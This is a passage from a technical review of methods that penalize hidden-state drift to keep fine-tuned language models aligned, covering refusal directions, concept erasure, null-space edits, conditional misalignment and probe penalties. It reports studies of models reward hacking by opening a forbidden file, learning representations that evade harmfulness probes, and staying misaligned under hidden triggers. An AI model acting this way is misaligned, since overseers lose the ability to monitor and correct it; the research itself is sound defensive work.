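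| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1 | 81.1 |

The success of the mixed direction suggests that different kinds of refusal share a common core. Adding any of the 11 directions also had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, which ranged from moral objections to complaints about missing information. Some sparse autoencoder features were likewise common to all the categories, and many were specific to a few.

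The single-direction result is therefore compatible with the later ones, but it is less reassuring about an anchor than it seems. A penalty has to cover every effective way to turn refusal off, because training needs only one. A developer who can penalize only one direction should compute it from many kinds of refusal, but even when Joad and colleagues removed the mixed direction, 13% to 31% of refusals remained.

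Recognizing a problem with a request is also partly separate from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and others that found a harmfulness direction at the instruction's tokens and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found a similar separation for unanswerable questions. Across 11 models, the direction for recognizing such questions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction. Keeping a model's representation of harmfulness stable may therefore not keep the model refusing.

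There is less evidence about other values, but the earlier results on honesty and emergent misalignment also point to several directions.

### Changes that leave the averages alone

A concept can also depend on how several coordinates combine, so that neither the average state nor any single direction reveals it. Suppose harmful requests produce the hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), but the two coordinates have the same sign in the harmful states and opposite signs in the harmless ones.

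A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results, so its average score is the same for both groups. After ordinary training, it would give every state a 50% chance of being harmful. A quadratic probe can multiply the two coordinates, which gives 1 for every harmful state and −1 for every harmless one.

Later layers can make the same distinction by computing |x + y| − |x − y| for a state (x, y), which gives 2 for the harmful states and −2 for the harmless ones. A small MLP can compute this exactly with ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

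Suppose the frozen upper layers decline a request when this quantity is positive, and training flips the sign of every state's second coordinate. The model then complies with the harmful requests and declines the harmless ones. Each group's average is still (0, 0), the first coordinate hasn't changed, and CKA is still 1 because the states have only been reflected. A penalty on any of these three measures would be zero, even though the squared distance between each state and its own reference would be 4.

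A penalty that matches only averages can also miss opposite changes in different subgroups. If the states for harmful requests in English shift by 2 and those for an equal number in French shift by −2, the overall average does not change.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method, also called LEACE, that makes the average states of two or more groups equal while changing the states as little as possible. The paper proves that, under the usual convex training losses, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if these averages are equal. In one test, LEACE erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The gap between men and women in how reliably a classifier recognized their professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining only the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158. The gap could grow because men and women can have equal average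 states overall but different averages within a profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same problem in four image models. They used LEACE to erase one attribute from pictures of celebrities while trying to preserve another, for 85 pairs of attributes. In all four models, the erased attribute remained detectable among pictures with the same label for the other attribute. They also proved that when the two attributes are associated, equalizing the averages both overall and within each label destroys the linear information about the label.

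Their alternative equalizes the averages within each label. An anchor could similarly match averages within subgroups, but it would protect only the subgroups the developer listed. If the subgroups are made ever smaller, the anchor eventually matches each example separately.

### Nonlinear encodings under training

Removing linear information from a frozen language model can make its predictions much worse. *LEACE* erased linear information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, and the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. But the frozen model couldn't adapt to the erasure, and the paper left open whether a model in training would get around it with a nonlinear encoding.

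Fel and colleagues have since seen this happen in an image model. They applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2 to erase information about the background of Waterbirds pictures, while all the model's layers continued to train. They then used probes to test whether the background could still be detected, and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random picture with one background above a random picture with the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

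At layer 9, the original probe scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The average states for land and water backgrounds were equal, but the states spread out around those averages in different directions, much as in the two-number example. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again, so later layers had evidently converted the nonlinear encoding back into a linear one.

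The refitted linear probe's score of 0.59 doesn't mean LEACE failed. He et al. point out that LEACE's guarantee applies to the data used to fit it, not automatically to new data. Even when the averages are equal, some linear scores can have an AUROC other than 0.5, because AUROC compares rankings, not averages.

The small simulated network from the previous section helps explain where such encodings come from. Even when its weights were random and the linear information had been erased, a nonlinear probe could account for about 94% of the variation in the unwanted concept. Repeated erasure during training increased the nonlinear part of the hidden state from about 8% to 28% of the state's typical size, and the next layer learned to use it. When Fel and colleagues replaced that layer with a linear readout, a nonlinear probe could still detect the concept, but the network's accuracy fell to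 50% because the readout couldn't use the nonlinear part.

This result applies most directly to anchors that match averages or chosen directions. LEACE removes a concept, whereas an anchor is meant to preserve the reference's states. Training on the Waterbirds labels also strongly rewarded the model for using the background. The experiment doesn't show that language models would form such an encoding under full hidden-state matching.

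### What matching every example rules out

If every hidden state at a layer exactly matches its own reference on the anchor inputs, then the averages, the spreads and anything a nonlinear probe could compute from those states must also match. Training therefore can't add an equal-mean encoding to that layer on those inputs. Matching only averages, projections or summary similarities doesn't guarantee this.

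When the match is only approximate, the earlier bound of K · d still holds for nonlinear encodings if d combines the distances at all the positions the output depends on. In the example with 25 places, the combined distance is the square root of 4, or 2, and the combined readout has strength 5. The bound is therefore 10, which equals the effect of the spread-out change. If we checked each place separately, with a distance of 0.4 and a readout of strength 1, we would expect an effect of only 0.4.

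The reference states also need to be complete. Dingeto trained models to bring their hidden states closer to imperfect reconstructions of those states. At every strength tested, this removed specific facts that probes could previously detect, because the reconstructions lacked that detail. The models still predicted text as well as before. The targets came from the model being trained, not a frozen copy, but compressed reference states could cause a similar loss. Recomputing the full reference states whenever the penalty needs them avoids this.

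## Choosing the inputs and token positions

Training can leave the hidden states almost unchanged at the matched token positions in the anchor inputs and still change them a lot on other text. Developers should therefore compute the penalty on answers as well as prompts, include text that the model currently writes, and cover many contexts, especially ones that resemble the new training data. They should also leave some categories of text out of the penalty to test how far its protection extends.

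### Weight changes that leave the anchor inputs alone

Consider one linear layer, which multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. If training adds ΔW to the matrix, the layer's output changes by ΔW x. Put the vectors from all the anchor inputs in the columns of a matrix A. The layer's outputs on those inputs stay exactly the same if:

ΔW A = 0

However large λ is, a penalty on the layer's outputs is zero when every row of the weight change ΔW is at right angles to every anchor vector. If the vectors have n dimensions and the anchor vectors span only r of them, each row can still change freely in the other n − r dimensions, called the null space.

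Suppose there are two anchor vectors in three dimensions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Only the direction (1, 1, −1) is at right angles to both. Suppose also that the layer has a single row of weights, (1, 1, 0), that its output is a score, and that the model declines a request when the score is positive. Both anchor inputs score 1. A third request, with the vector (1, 1, 0), scores 2.

Suppose the third request has a target score of −2 in the new training data. Subtracting twice the free direction from the weights gives (−1, −1, 2). Both anchor inputs still score 1, but the third request scores −2, so the model complies with it. The penalty and the task loss are both zero. Freezing every later layer wouldn't prevent this, because the state that reaches those layers has changed.

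A request outside the anchor inputs also keeps its old score if its vector is a linear combination of the anchor vectors, such as their sum (1, 1, 2). A transformer isn't linear as a whole, so this holds only within each linear layer, but it suggests why an anchor might better protect text that resembles the anchor inputs.

A third anchor vector pointing in a new direction would close the gap in this example. Real anchor inputs can contain tens of thousands of tokens, while a hidden state has only a few thousand numbers, so the anchor vectors may well span the whole space. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which uses null spaces to resist malicious fine-tuning, reports that the exact null space can vanish as the number of samples grows. In that case, its method uses the directions in which the samples vary least.

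Weight changes along those directions add little to the penalty. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the anchor vectors x. If training changes one row of weights by δ, the average squared change in that row's output is δᵀCδ. Suppose the anchor vectors have an average squared size of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A weight change of length 1 adds 100 to the average squared distance if it is along the first direction, but only 0.01 if it is along the second. On a text whose vector has a component of 5 along the second direction, that second change shifts the output by 5. If the output is the log-odds of declining, a drop of 5 is enough to lower the probability of declining from 92% to 8%.

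More generally, if the average squared change on the anchor inputs is at most b, the largest possible squared change on another text x is:

b · xᵀC⁻¹x

The factor xᵀC⁻¹x is 2,500 for the text above, but 1 for a text with a component of 10 along the well-covered direction and nothing along the other. A developer could use this factor to find texts that the anchor inputs cover poorly, though it describes a single layer and no one seems to have tried it for this purpose.

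In real models, the inputs to a layer can leave many directions almost unused. Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, had Qwen2.5-3B write out solutions to mathematics problems and collected the vectors entering its linear layers at every token. They then counted the directions left over after the strongest ones accounted for 99% of the total squared size. On average, 34% of the dimensions entering the attention blocks were left over, 29% of those entering the MLPs and 45% of those inside the MLPs. The share fell from 67% at the first layer's attention block to 19% at layer 30. A few very large coordinates could inflate these figures.

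The method restricts LoRA updates to the leftover directions. The model learned new tasks about as well as with ordinary LoRA, while its accuracy on reasoning problems stayed close to its starting level, even on benchmarks that weren't used to choose the directions. This helps a developer who wants to preserve mathematical ability while teaching the model something else. For an alignment anchor, it also means that the leftover directions leave enough room to learn real tasks, including harmful ones.

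### Editing thousands of facts around protected inputs

Model editing demonstrates this more directly. It aims to change particular facts in a model, such as the capital of a country, by adjusting a few weight matrices. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) edits the last matrix of selected MLPs. This matrix turns a vector called a key into the MLP's output. The key encodes a subject and a relation, such as the latest Olympic Games and where they took place, and the output encodes the answer.

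To protect existing knowledge, AlphaEdit collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. It finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues are below 0.01 and builds a matrix P that projects onto them. Every edit has the form ΔP, so that:

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

The equality would be exact if the eigenvalues were zero. Within that restriction, the method searches for the smallest edit that gets the new facts right without disturbing earlier edits.

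Fang, Jiang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, each replacing a true fact with a false one. The model preferred the new answer for 8% of these facts before editing and 99% after, or 94% when the prompts were paraphrased. Scores on six general language tasks held up even after 3,000 edits. The overall distribution of hidden states on 1,000 factual prompts also stayed nearly the same, although individual states may have moved.

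Although the projection protected 100,000 facts, facts close to the edited ones fared worse. On questions that asked for the same relation about a related subject, accuracy fell from 89% to 68%. The projection still helped. MEMIT, an earlier method that balances old and new facts without a projection, had a lower edit success rate (66%) and lower accuracy on the neighboring facts (52%).

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these results and then tested larger numbers of edits. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, which is chance level. Llama 3 8B also became much worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. One possible reason is that the protected keys still vary slightly in the supposedly free directions, so a large enough total change affects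 them. The method also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently. The edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their other scores were good, which may be due to a fault in the published code or to real damage to the models.

AlphaEdit enforces its constraint exactly and is designed to find directions in which the model can still change, whereas a matching penalty only discourages some changes. But gradient descent under a strong penalty should favor much the same directions, since moving along them increases the penalty least. The distance on the anchor inputs can therefore stay small while thousands of answers change on other inputs.

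The same method can also protect safety if the developer builds the projection from the model's states on harmful prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school mathematics. The model's average harmful score was 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for AsFT, the weight-based method described earlier, and its accuracy was slightly higher. Part of the gain may come from the way they initialized the adapters, because that step also used the harmful prompts.

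### How far alignment data protects other categories

Azarbal and colleagues found that the effect of alignment data depends heavily on its category. When they trained a model on greatest common divisors and it became sycophantic, only alignment data on the same topic, not data from more distant categories, prevented sycophancy on that topic.

They studied the pattern more closely in a toy experiment. Gemma 2 2B learned to name a color when given a point and a trigger word. The triggers came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. One rule linked points to colors when the trigger was a real word, and another applied when it was a random string. The model learned both rules perfectly, including for triggers it hadn't seen in training.

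Azarbal and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on nine new positive-emotion words with different colors. It learned the new colors, but its accuracy on every other category dropped to zero. To restore that accuracy, they added a single trigger from another category, paired with 20 points and the original colors. The model got that trigger right but usually not others from the same category. But adding one random string restored much of the accuracy on the other random strings.

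Five triggers from one category worked better. Accuracy rose on the rest of that category. When the triggers were objects, foods, actions or animals, accuracy also rose on categories that had no examples in the repair data. Negative emotions were the hardest to repair. Accuracy improved slowly even within that category, and the improvement rarely spread to other categories.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to similarity in meaning, since negative emotions are the category closest to the positive emotions being changed. An example with a linear layer suggests why similar text is hard to protect. Suppose the new task has the vector (1, 0.1) and the protected text has (1, −0.1). To change the task's score by 4 without changing the protected text's score, the weights must change by (2, 20). If the protected text were (0, 1) instead, a change of (4, 0) would be enough. Training may never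 reach the much larger change needed to separate similar texts, and that change would also affect any other text with a sizable second coordinate.

These experiments mixed in examples instead of matching hidden states, so the exact numbers of triggers don't apply to hidden-state matching, but the general advice probably does. Alignment data about distant topics may do little for topics close to the new task, where the model is most likely to go wrong. Variety also helps. In the experiment with bad medical advice, a more diverse set of safety examples worked better than a set with only 221 distinct ones.

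### Fixes that fail when the context changes

A model can also behave well on a topic in one context and badly in another. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies for emergent misalignment and found that, after any of them, a model could still be misaligned when a cue from the training data was present.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness didn't fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

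The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations, making it 20% of the data. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate with the template was 31.2%. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, both models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

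Training on good conversations afterward worked better, but after 10,000 examples GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python template, about ten times as often as without it.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, trains the model with a system prompt that requests the bad behavior, so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unprompted. But the prompt became a cue for the behavior, and so did other prompts that resembled it. Some models trained with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters took on a Hitler persona even with a system prompt that prohibited it.

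This kind of separation can arise without benign data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes models that were trained only on harmful examples with a trigger and were still misaligned mostly when the trigger was present.

None of these experiments used a hidden-state anchor, but they suggest that if the anchor inputs were all ordinary conversations, the model could match the reference on those and still behave differently whenever a prompt looked like the task data. They also weaken the case for relying on safe examples alone. Kaczér and colleagues achieved a 94% reduction by mixing in such examples, but they measured it on a fixed set of 24 questions, so it may not hold for prompts designed to resemble the training data.

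*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that prompts are more likely to bring back the suppressed behavior when they produce hidden states similar to those of the training context. Similar wording isn't a reliable guide to which prompts are risky, so developers could search for anchor contexts by comparing hidden states as well as by paraphrasing the prompts they already have.

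Training in the context where the problem appears can remove much of it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (June 2026) tested this on models inoculated against bad sports advice. These models gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time when the inoculation prompt was added back. The models then wrote answers without that prompt, and one pass of output-level consistency training (BCT) taught them to give the same answers with it. Fewer than 200 examples brought the rate close to zero, and paraphrased prompts caused misalignment at most 3% of the time. An extra pass on 200 ordinary instructions helped much less. The paper didn't test hidden-state matching on this problem.

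### Prompt tokens and answer tokens

That paper also gives the best evidence on which token positions to match. It compared BCT with ACT, which matches hidden states on the final tokens that a clean prompt and a misleading prompt have in common.

Irpan and colleagues restricted ACT to that ending because the models' behavior diverged when ACT matched all positions. The restriction made training more stable but gives less protection when a jailbreak puts its own text at the end. With an ordinary anchor, the trained model and the reference process the same text, so every token has an exact counterpart and the developer can include the whole conversation.

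ACT, which matches hidden states on the shared prompt tokens, reduced sycophancy on all five models. A misleading hint raised the chance of the suggested answer by 18 to 44 percentage points before training, by about 2 points or less after ACT, and by 12 to 42 points after BCT. On the standard sycophancy questions, the two methods had similar averages, but ACT did better on four of the five models. BCT's average came mostly from a large drop in sycophancy on the fifth.

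The results were very different when the problem was in the answer or built up over a conversation. One test used prefill attacks and measured how much the prefill increased compliance.

In the other test, the model received a neutral rejection, such as a request to try again, after every answer for 20 turns. Gemma 3 27B tends to respond to this with language that resembles growing distress. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 for frustration, and the model could also issue a command to delete itself. The table gives the share of last-turn answers that scored at least 5 and the share of conversations in which the model issued the command. All figures are percentages.

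| Test | No training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 50 | 0 |
| Prefill attacks, Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 80 | 0 |
| High frustration, open-ended requests | 62.4 | 89.6 | 0 |
| High frustration, puzzles | 89.3 | 86.7 | 0 |
| Self-deletion, open-ended requests | 42 | 45 | 2 |
| Self-deletion, puzzles | 47 | 39 | 0 |

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* attributes the prefill result to token order. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the prompt's hidden states are the same with or without a prefill after it, and a loss on those states has nothing to correct. BCT instead trained the model's predictions at each prefill token toward what the frozen model would have predicted at the very start of its answer.

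This explains why ACT didn't help, but not why Gemma became so much more vulnerable, since a loss of zero should leave the model as it was. The ACT-trained Llama model also lost about nine points on a general knowledge test, so something besides the degenerate loss must have affected training. The comparison with BCT was also slightly uneven, because BCT used some additional examples of refusals.

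The paper suggests two reasons why ACT failed on repeated rejection. First, the clean prompt contained only the original question, while the matched text also included the model's last answer and the user's rejection, which left much of the matched text without a proper counterpart. Second, squared distance weights every coordinate equally, although frustration may depend on only a few directions. The paper doesn't test either explanation directly. Ordinary instruction training also raised the rate of high frustration on open-ended requests, to 78.4%, so part of ACT's increase there may come from fine-tuning in general. On puzzles, ACT slightly reduced high frustration on the last turn but raised the average score over the whole conversation from 4.5 to 5.3.

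The missing counterpart wouldn't affect an ordinary anchor, because it runs the reference on the entire conversation. But an anchor computed on single questions would not directly constrain the hidden states 20 turns into an argument. If the reference shows frustration or goes along with prefills, as these untrained models did, even perfect matching would preserve those behaviors.

BCT also had failures when the format changed. One test used biographical facts to nudge the model it had trained to stay calm toward a harmful persona. BCT raised the model's average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 when those facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. The effect on refusals is unclear because the paper describes the same rise on harmful requests, from 49% to 87%, once as the share refused and once as the share of successful attacks.

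### Putting the anchor inputs together

Most harmful behavior appears in answers, so the anchor inputs should include complete answers. Matching only the prompt leaves out the states at every later token, where the model either keeps refusing or starts to comply. The inputs should also include long conversations and answers with prefilled openings, provided the reference handles them acceptably.

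Some of the answers should come from the model in training. A fixed set of answers covers text the reference was likely to write, but the model may start to produce quite different text as training proceeds. The developer can periodically have the current model answer the anchor prompts, run both it and the frozen reference on those answers, and match their hidden states.

Two results support using a model's own text, but only indirectly, because they concern the text a model learns to produce, not the text on which a penalty compares hidden states. Irpan and colleagues found that training on answers from an older model gave worse results than training on fresh ones in nearly every comparison. Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation prompting to train GPT-4.1 on false answers. Restoring the training prompt then caused misalignment 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself,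 and 21.6% if another model had. One of the other models they tested did not benefit from using its own answers.

Using only the current model's answers would be a mistake, though. If the current model begins to comply with a dangerous request, the reference might continue that answer when given its opening, just as the untrained models did with prefills. The two models' hidden states could then be similar in the middle of an answer that the reference would never have begun. The penalty should therefore also be computed on answers written by the reference, and an output KL penalty on the first few tokens would help to detect the change where it starts.

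Varying the context matters as much as varying the topic. If the task data consists of Python code, the anchor inputs should include safe requests in code templates, with several system prompts and in both short and long conversations. The penalty on these inputs will also suppress some of what the task is meant to teach. The developer can reduce this effect by choosing requests that share the task's format but not its content, such as a question about gender roles inside a coding template.

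The developer should hold some categories and formats out of the penalty for testing. In the toy experiment, the model could answer correctly for the one trigger in the repair data and still fail on others from the same category, so good results on the anchor inputs are weak evidence about other inputs. The most useful categories to hold out are those closest to the new task, because they are the hardest to protect, along with a few distant ones for comparison. If a held-out category fails and the developer adds it to the penalty, they need to hold out a new one.

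## Setting the strength under training pressure

Raising the penalty weight λ prevents a change in behavior only if training can't easily produce that change in a way the penalty doesn't cover. If it can, a larger λ mostly shifts the change to the parts of the model that the penalty misses. Developers should combine a higher λ with an output KL penalty, reduce the training pressure where they can, and keep both penalties on during any later training.

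### Two routes to the same behavior

Suppose the task rewards a change in behavior of size 1, and training can produce it in two ways. It can shift the matched hidden states by a, or it can change something the penalty doesn't measure by b, such as a layer above the last matched one. If the two contributions add, the total loss is:

(1 − a − b)² + λa² + μb²

The first term is the task loss. The last term stands for anything else that makes the unmatched change costly, such as weight decay or other training data that the change would spoil. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero, so:

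λa = μb = 1 − a − b

Training moves along each route until a little more movement would raise some terms of the loss as much as it lowers others. The table gives the solution for several values of λ and μ.

| λ | μ | Matched change a | Unmatched change b | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.952 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.901 | 0.910 |
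| 0.1 | 10 | 0.901 | 0.009 | 0.910 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.524 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

With μ = 0.1, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 cuts a from 0.476 to 0.009, so the squared distance in the developer's logs falls by a factor of about 2,800. But the total change falls only from 0.952 to 0.910, because b rises from 0.476 to 0.901. With μ = 10, the same increase in λ cuts the total from 0.910 to 0.167.

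No value of λ can bring the total below 1/(1 + μ), which is 0.909 when μ is 0.1. To go lower, the developer has to make the unmatched route harder for training to use or reduce the pressure from the task. If we multiply the task loss by a pressure p, the lowest possible total becomes p/(p + μ). Cutting p from 1 to 0.01 lowers it from 0.909 to 0.091. Removing harmful examples from the training data or giving them less weight reduces this pressure, so it helps on every route, including those nobody has thought of.

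The order of the changes can mislead a developer who watches only the distance. With λ = 10, μ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, the first step of gradient descent moves both a and b to 0.1, because the penalties have no gradient at the start. After ten steps, a has fallen to 0.04 and b has reached 0.59. The distance peaks early and then shrinks, which can look as though the anchor is pulling the model back, but the behavior keeps changing. Stopping after the first step would have limited a + b to 0.2, so a short training run also restrains both routes.

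An output KL penalty limits the total instead. Adding a term κ(a + b)² keeps the total at or below 1/(1 + κ), or 0.091 for κ = 10, however weakly either route is penalized. This fits the sweeps by Kaczér and colleagues, in which a larger λ reduced general misalignment with KL but not with LDIFS, although an LDIFS penalty too weak to constrain training would explain the LDIFS result equally well. The KL term covers only the texts it is computed on, so b can still grow on others.

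Some evidence supports raising two penalties together. The literature review *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes reinforcement-learning experiments on four models that could earn reward by cheating on programming tasks. The reward included a KL penalty and a penalty from a deception probe. Raising both penalties made honest behavior substantially more likely, and at high enough settings the honest models passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat. Neither penalty matched hidden states, so the result supports the general approach more than any particular value of λ.

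Real routes are rarely this separate, and nobody can measure μ directly in a model. A developer can still get a rough idea by training at several values of λ and recording the distance and the behavior. If both fall as λ rises, the penalty is preventing the change. If only the distance falls, training is moving the change elsewhere. If neither falls, the penalty is probably slack.

### What a hard constraint alters

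A hard constraint fixes the matched change at zero, or keeps it below a set limit, instead of penalizing it. It does not limit change through the other route. In the two-route model with μ = 0.1, setting a to exactly zero gives b = 0.909, almost the same total as with λ = 10.

A hard constraint protects against a rise in pressure on the matched route. Suppose a is the only route, the penalty strength λ is 10 and the pressure p from the task is 100. Because p is much larger than λ, the penalty allows a change of p/(p + λ), or about 0.909, while a hard constraint would allow no change.

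Freezing the lower layers is the simplest hard constraint, and it holds on every text. Developers who want those layers to keep learning can set a limit on the average distance and adjust λ during training, raising it when the distance exceeds the limit and lowering it when the distance is well below. They then don't have to choose a value for λ directly, which would have a different effect depending on whether the code sums or averages over tokens. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used a multiplier of this kind to keep two types of response at a ratio of 60 to 40 while training Gemma 3 12B. The technique is therefore practical at that scale, though apparently no one has tried it on hidden-state distance.

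As a penalty on a concept gets stronger, its effect approaches that of removing the concept's direction altogether. Fel and colleagues analyzed how training rebuilds a removed concept and extended that analysis to residual networks. In these networks, every block below the point of removal receives the same signal to rebuild the concept, and only the last of those blocks has any output weights that the signal can't reach. A stronger penalty doesn't weaken this signal, because the signal comes from the task error that the penalty leaves behind.

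The routes also develop at different speeds. In their small simulated network, the linear encoding grew back quickly, while the nonlinear one started slowly because the next layer had to learn to read it almost from scratch. A penalty strength that is enough for a short run may therefore fail in a longer one, as it did when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained past the first pass. Matching the full hidden states exactly would block both encodings at that layer on the anchor inputs, but it would not prevent changes in later layers or on other texts.

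### Why the pressure favors broad misalignment

Training pressure can also change behavior that the training data doesn't cover. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by general misalignment being an easier solution than misalignment limited to the training task. General misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights and is more stable.

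Learning to give bad advice in general can take a smaller weight change than learning to give bad advice only on medical questions. Suppose a model's score for giving bad advice is a weighted sum of two features of the question, one that all requests for advice share and one that marks medical topics. A medical question has the vector (1, 0.5) and a legal question has (1, 0). The training data requires the medical score to rise by 1. The smallest weight change that achieves this is (0.8, 0.4), with a length of 0.89, and it also raises the legal score by 0.8. Keeping the legal score unchanged requires a change of (0, 2), which is more than twice as long. Gradient descent finds the shorter change because every step on a medical question is proportional to (1, 0.5).

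A KL penalty on legal questions can force the longer, narrower change. But Kaczér and colleagues call this defense fragile, because Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that misalignment generalized after minimal training without the penalty.

In the example, this can happen if the penalty left the task only partly learned. Suppose the anchored run ends at (0, 1), so the medical score has risen by only 0.5. Once the penalty is removed, further training on medical questions makes up the missing 0.5 with a change of (0.4, 0.2), which raises the legal score by 0.4. If the anchored run had reached (0, 2), no task error would remain and the weights would not change. Real training is noisier, and if the general solution is more stable, the model may drift toward it anyway.

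An anchor therefore protects a model only as long as every later training run includes it. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own servers can apply the penalty to each customer's run, but a developer that publishes the weights can't. Tests of what happens after the penalty ends should also keep the length of the training answers constant, since Rao and colleagues at first misjudged how durable realignment was because of differences in length.

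Broad misalignment also varies from prompt to prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models in 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset and tested them on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. They used the original model to measure how far each prompt's hidden state was from the average for the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

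The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well anyone could predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, though the pattern appeared at many layers. In every dataset except the insecure-code one, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer were also closer to the training data, which could explain part of the effect in those three datasets.

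The format of the data also mattered. The same content caused about half as much misalignment when written as programming tasks as it did when written as requests for advice. The test questions were more similar to the advice format.

Li and colleagues argue against explaining emergent misalignment as the adoption of an evil persona, but their results are compatible with an easier general solution. In the example, the change (0.8, 0.4) affects another text in proportion to what that text shares with the medical question. It raises the legal score by 0.8, but raises the score of a text with the vector (0.2, 0) by only 0.16. This suggests λ need not be the same for every anchor input. Before training, a developer could measure how far each anchor input is from the task data and give more weight to the nearest ones, where the pressure is likely to be greatest.

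### Gradients through a measured state

A penalty on a model's internals can change what the model does, or it can change only how the model represents what it does. The balance depends partly on where the gradient flows. Suppose a model writes an answer y with probability π(y), and a probe gives the hidden states for that answer a score s, where a higher score means more harmful. The gradient of the expected score is:

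E[s · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s]

The first term makes high-scoring answers less likely. The second lowers an answer's score without making the model less likely to write it. Researchers call the gradient attached when training uses both terms. In reinforcement learning, they can detach it by treating the score as a fixed number, which drops the second term. The hidden states still change as the weights change, but training no longer pushes them directly toward a lower score.

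Fel and colleagues compared the two on a number puzzle called Countdown. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, had to combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, but the prompt gave only a range that contained the target. A second file held the exact value, and the model was told not to open it. The reward was slightly higher for solving the puzzle in fewer attempts, so the model could gain by opening the file. It could also earn the full reward without doing so, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

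Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of runs to opening it in 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a penalty based on how strongly hidden states represented the forbidden action. Cheating stopped within about ten updates whether the gradient was attached or detached, and the rate of honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. A penalty along a random direction had no such effect.

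The difference was in how accurate the original probe remained. Fel and colleagues tested it on runs that the untrained model had produced and each trained model had reprocessed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, started at 0.98. With attached gradients it fell to 0.57 by update 150, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the detached versions it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe recovered 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the information was still there in a form the original probe couldn't detect.

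They also adjusted the penalty's strength to the task. Each update compared 32 runs on the same puzzle, and the penalty's weight shrank when the rewards for those runs were closer together than at the start of training. A fixed weight might have outweighed the task's training signal once nearly every run succeeded. An anchor could use a similar rule. Near the reference, a matching penalty allows a shift of −g/(2λ), as derived earlier, so changing λ in proportion to the size of the task gradient g would keep the size of that shift constant.

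Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful requests isolate the effect of the gradient more cleanly. In the starting setup, the training loss's gradient reached the model only through its word probabilities. Adding a fixed probe's loss on the model's own hidden states lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 for Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 for Llama, to 0.74. In a longer Mistral run, with 400 updates through a probe, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. These were single runs, but the direction agrees with the Countdown results, which are averages over three runs.

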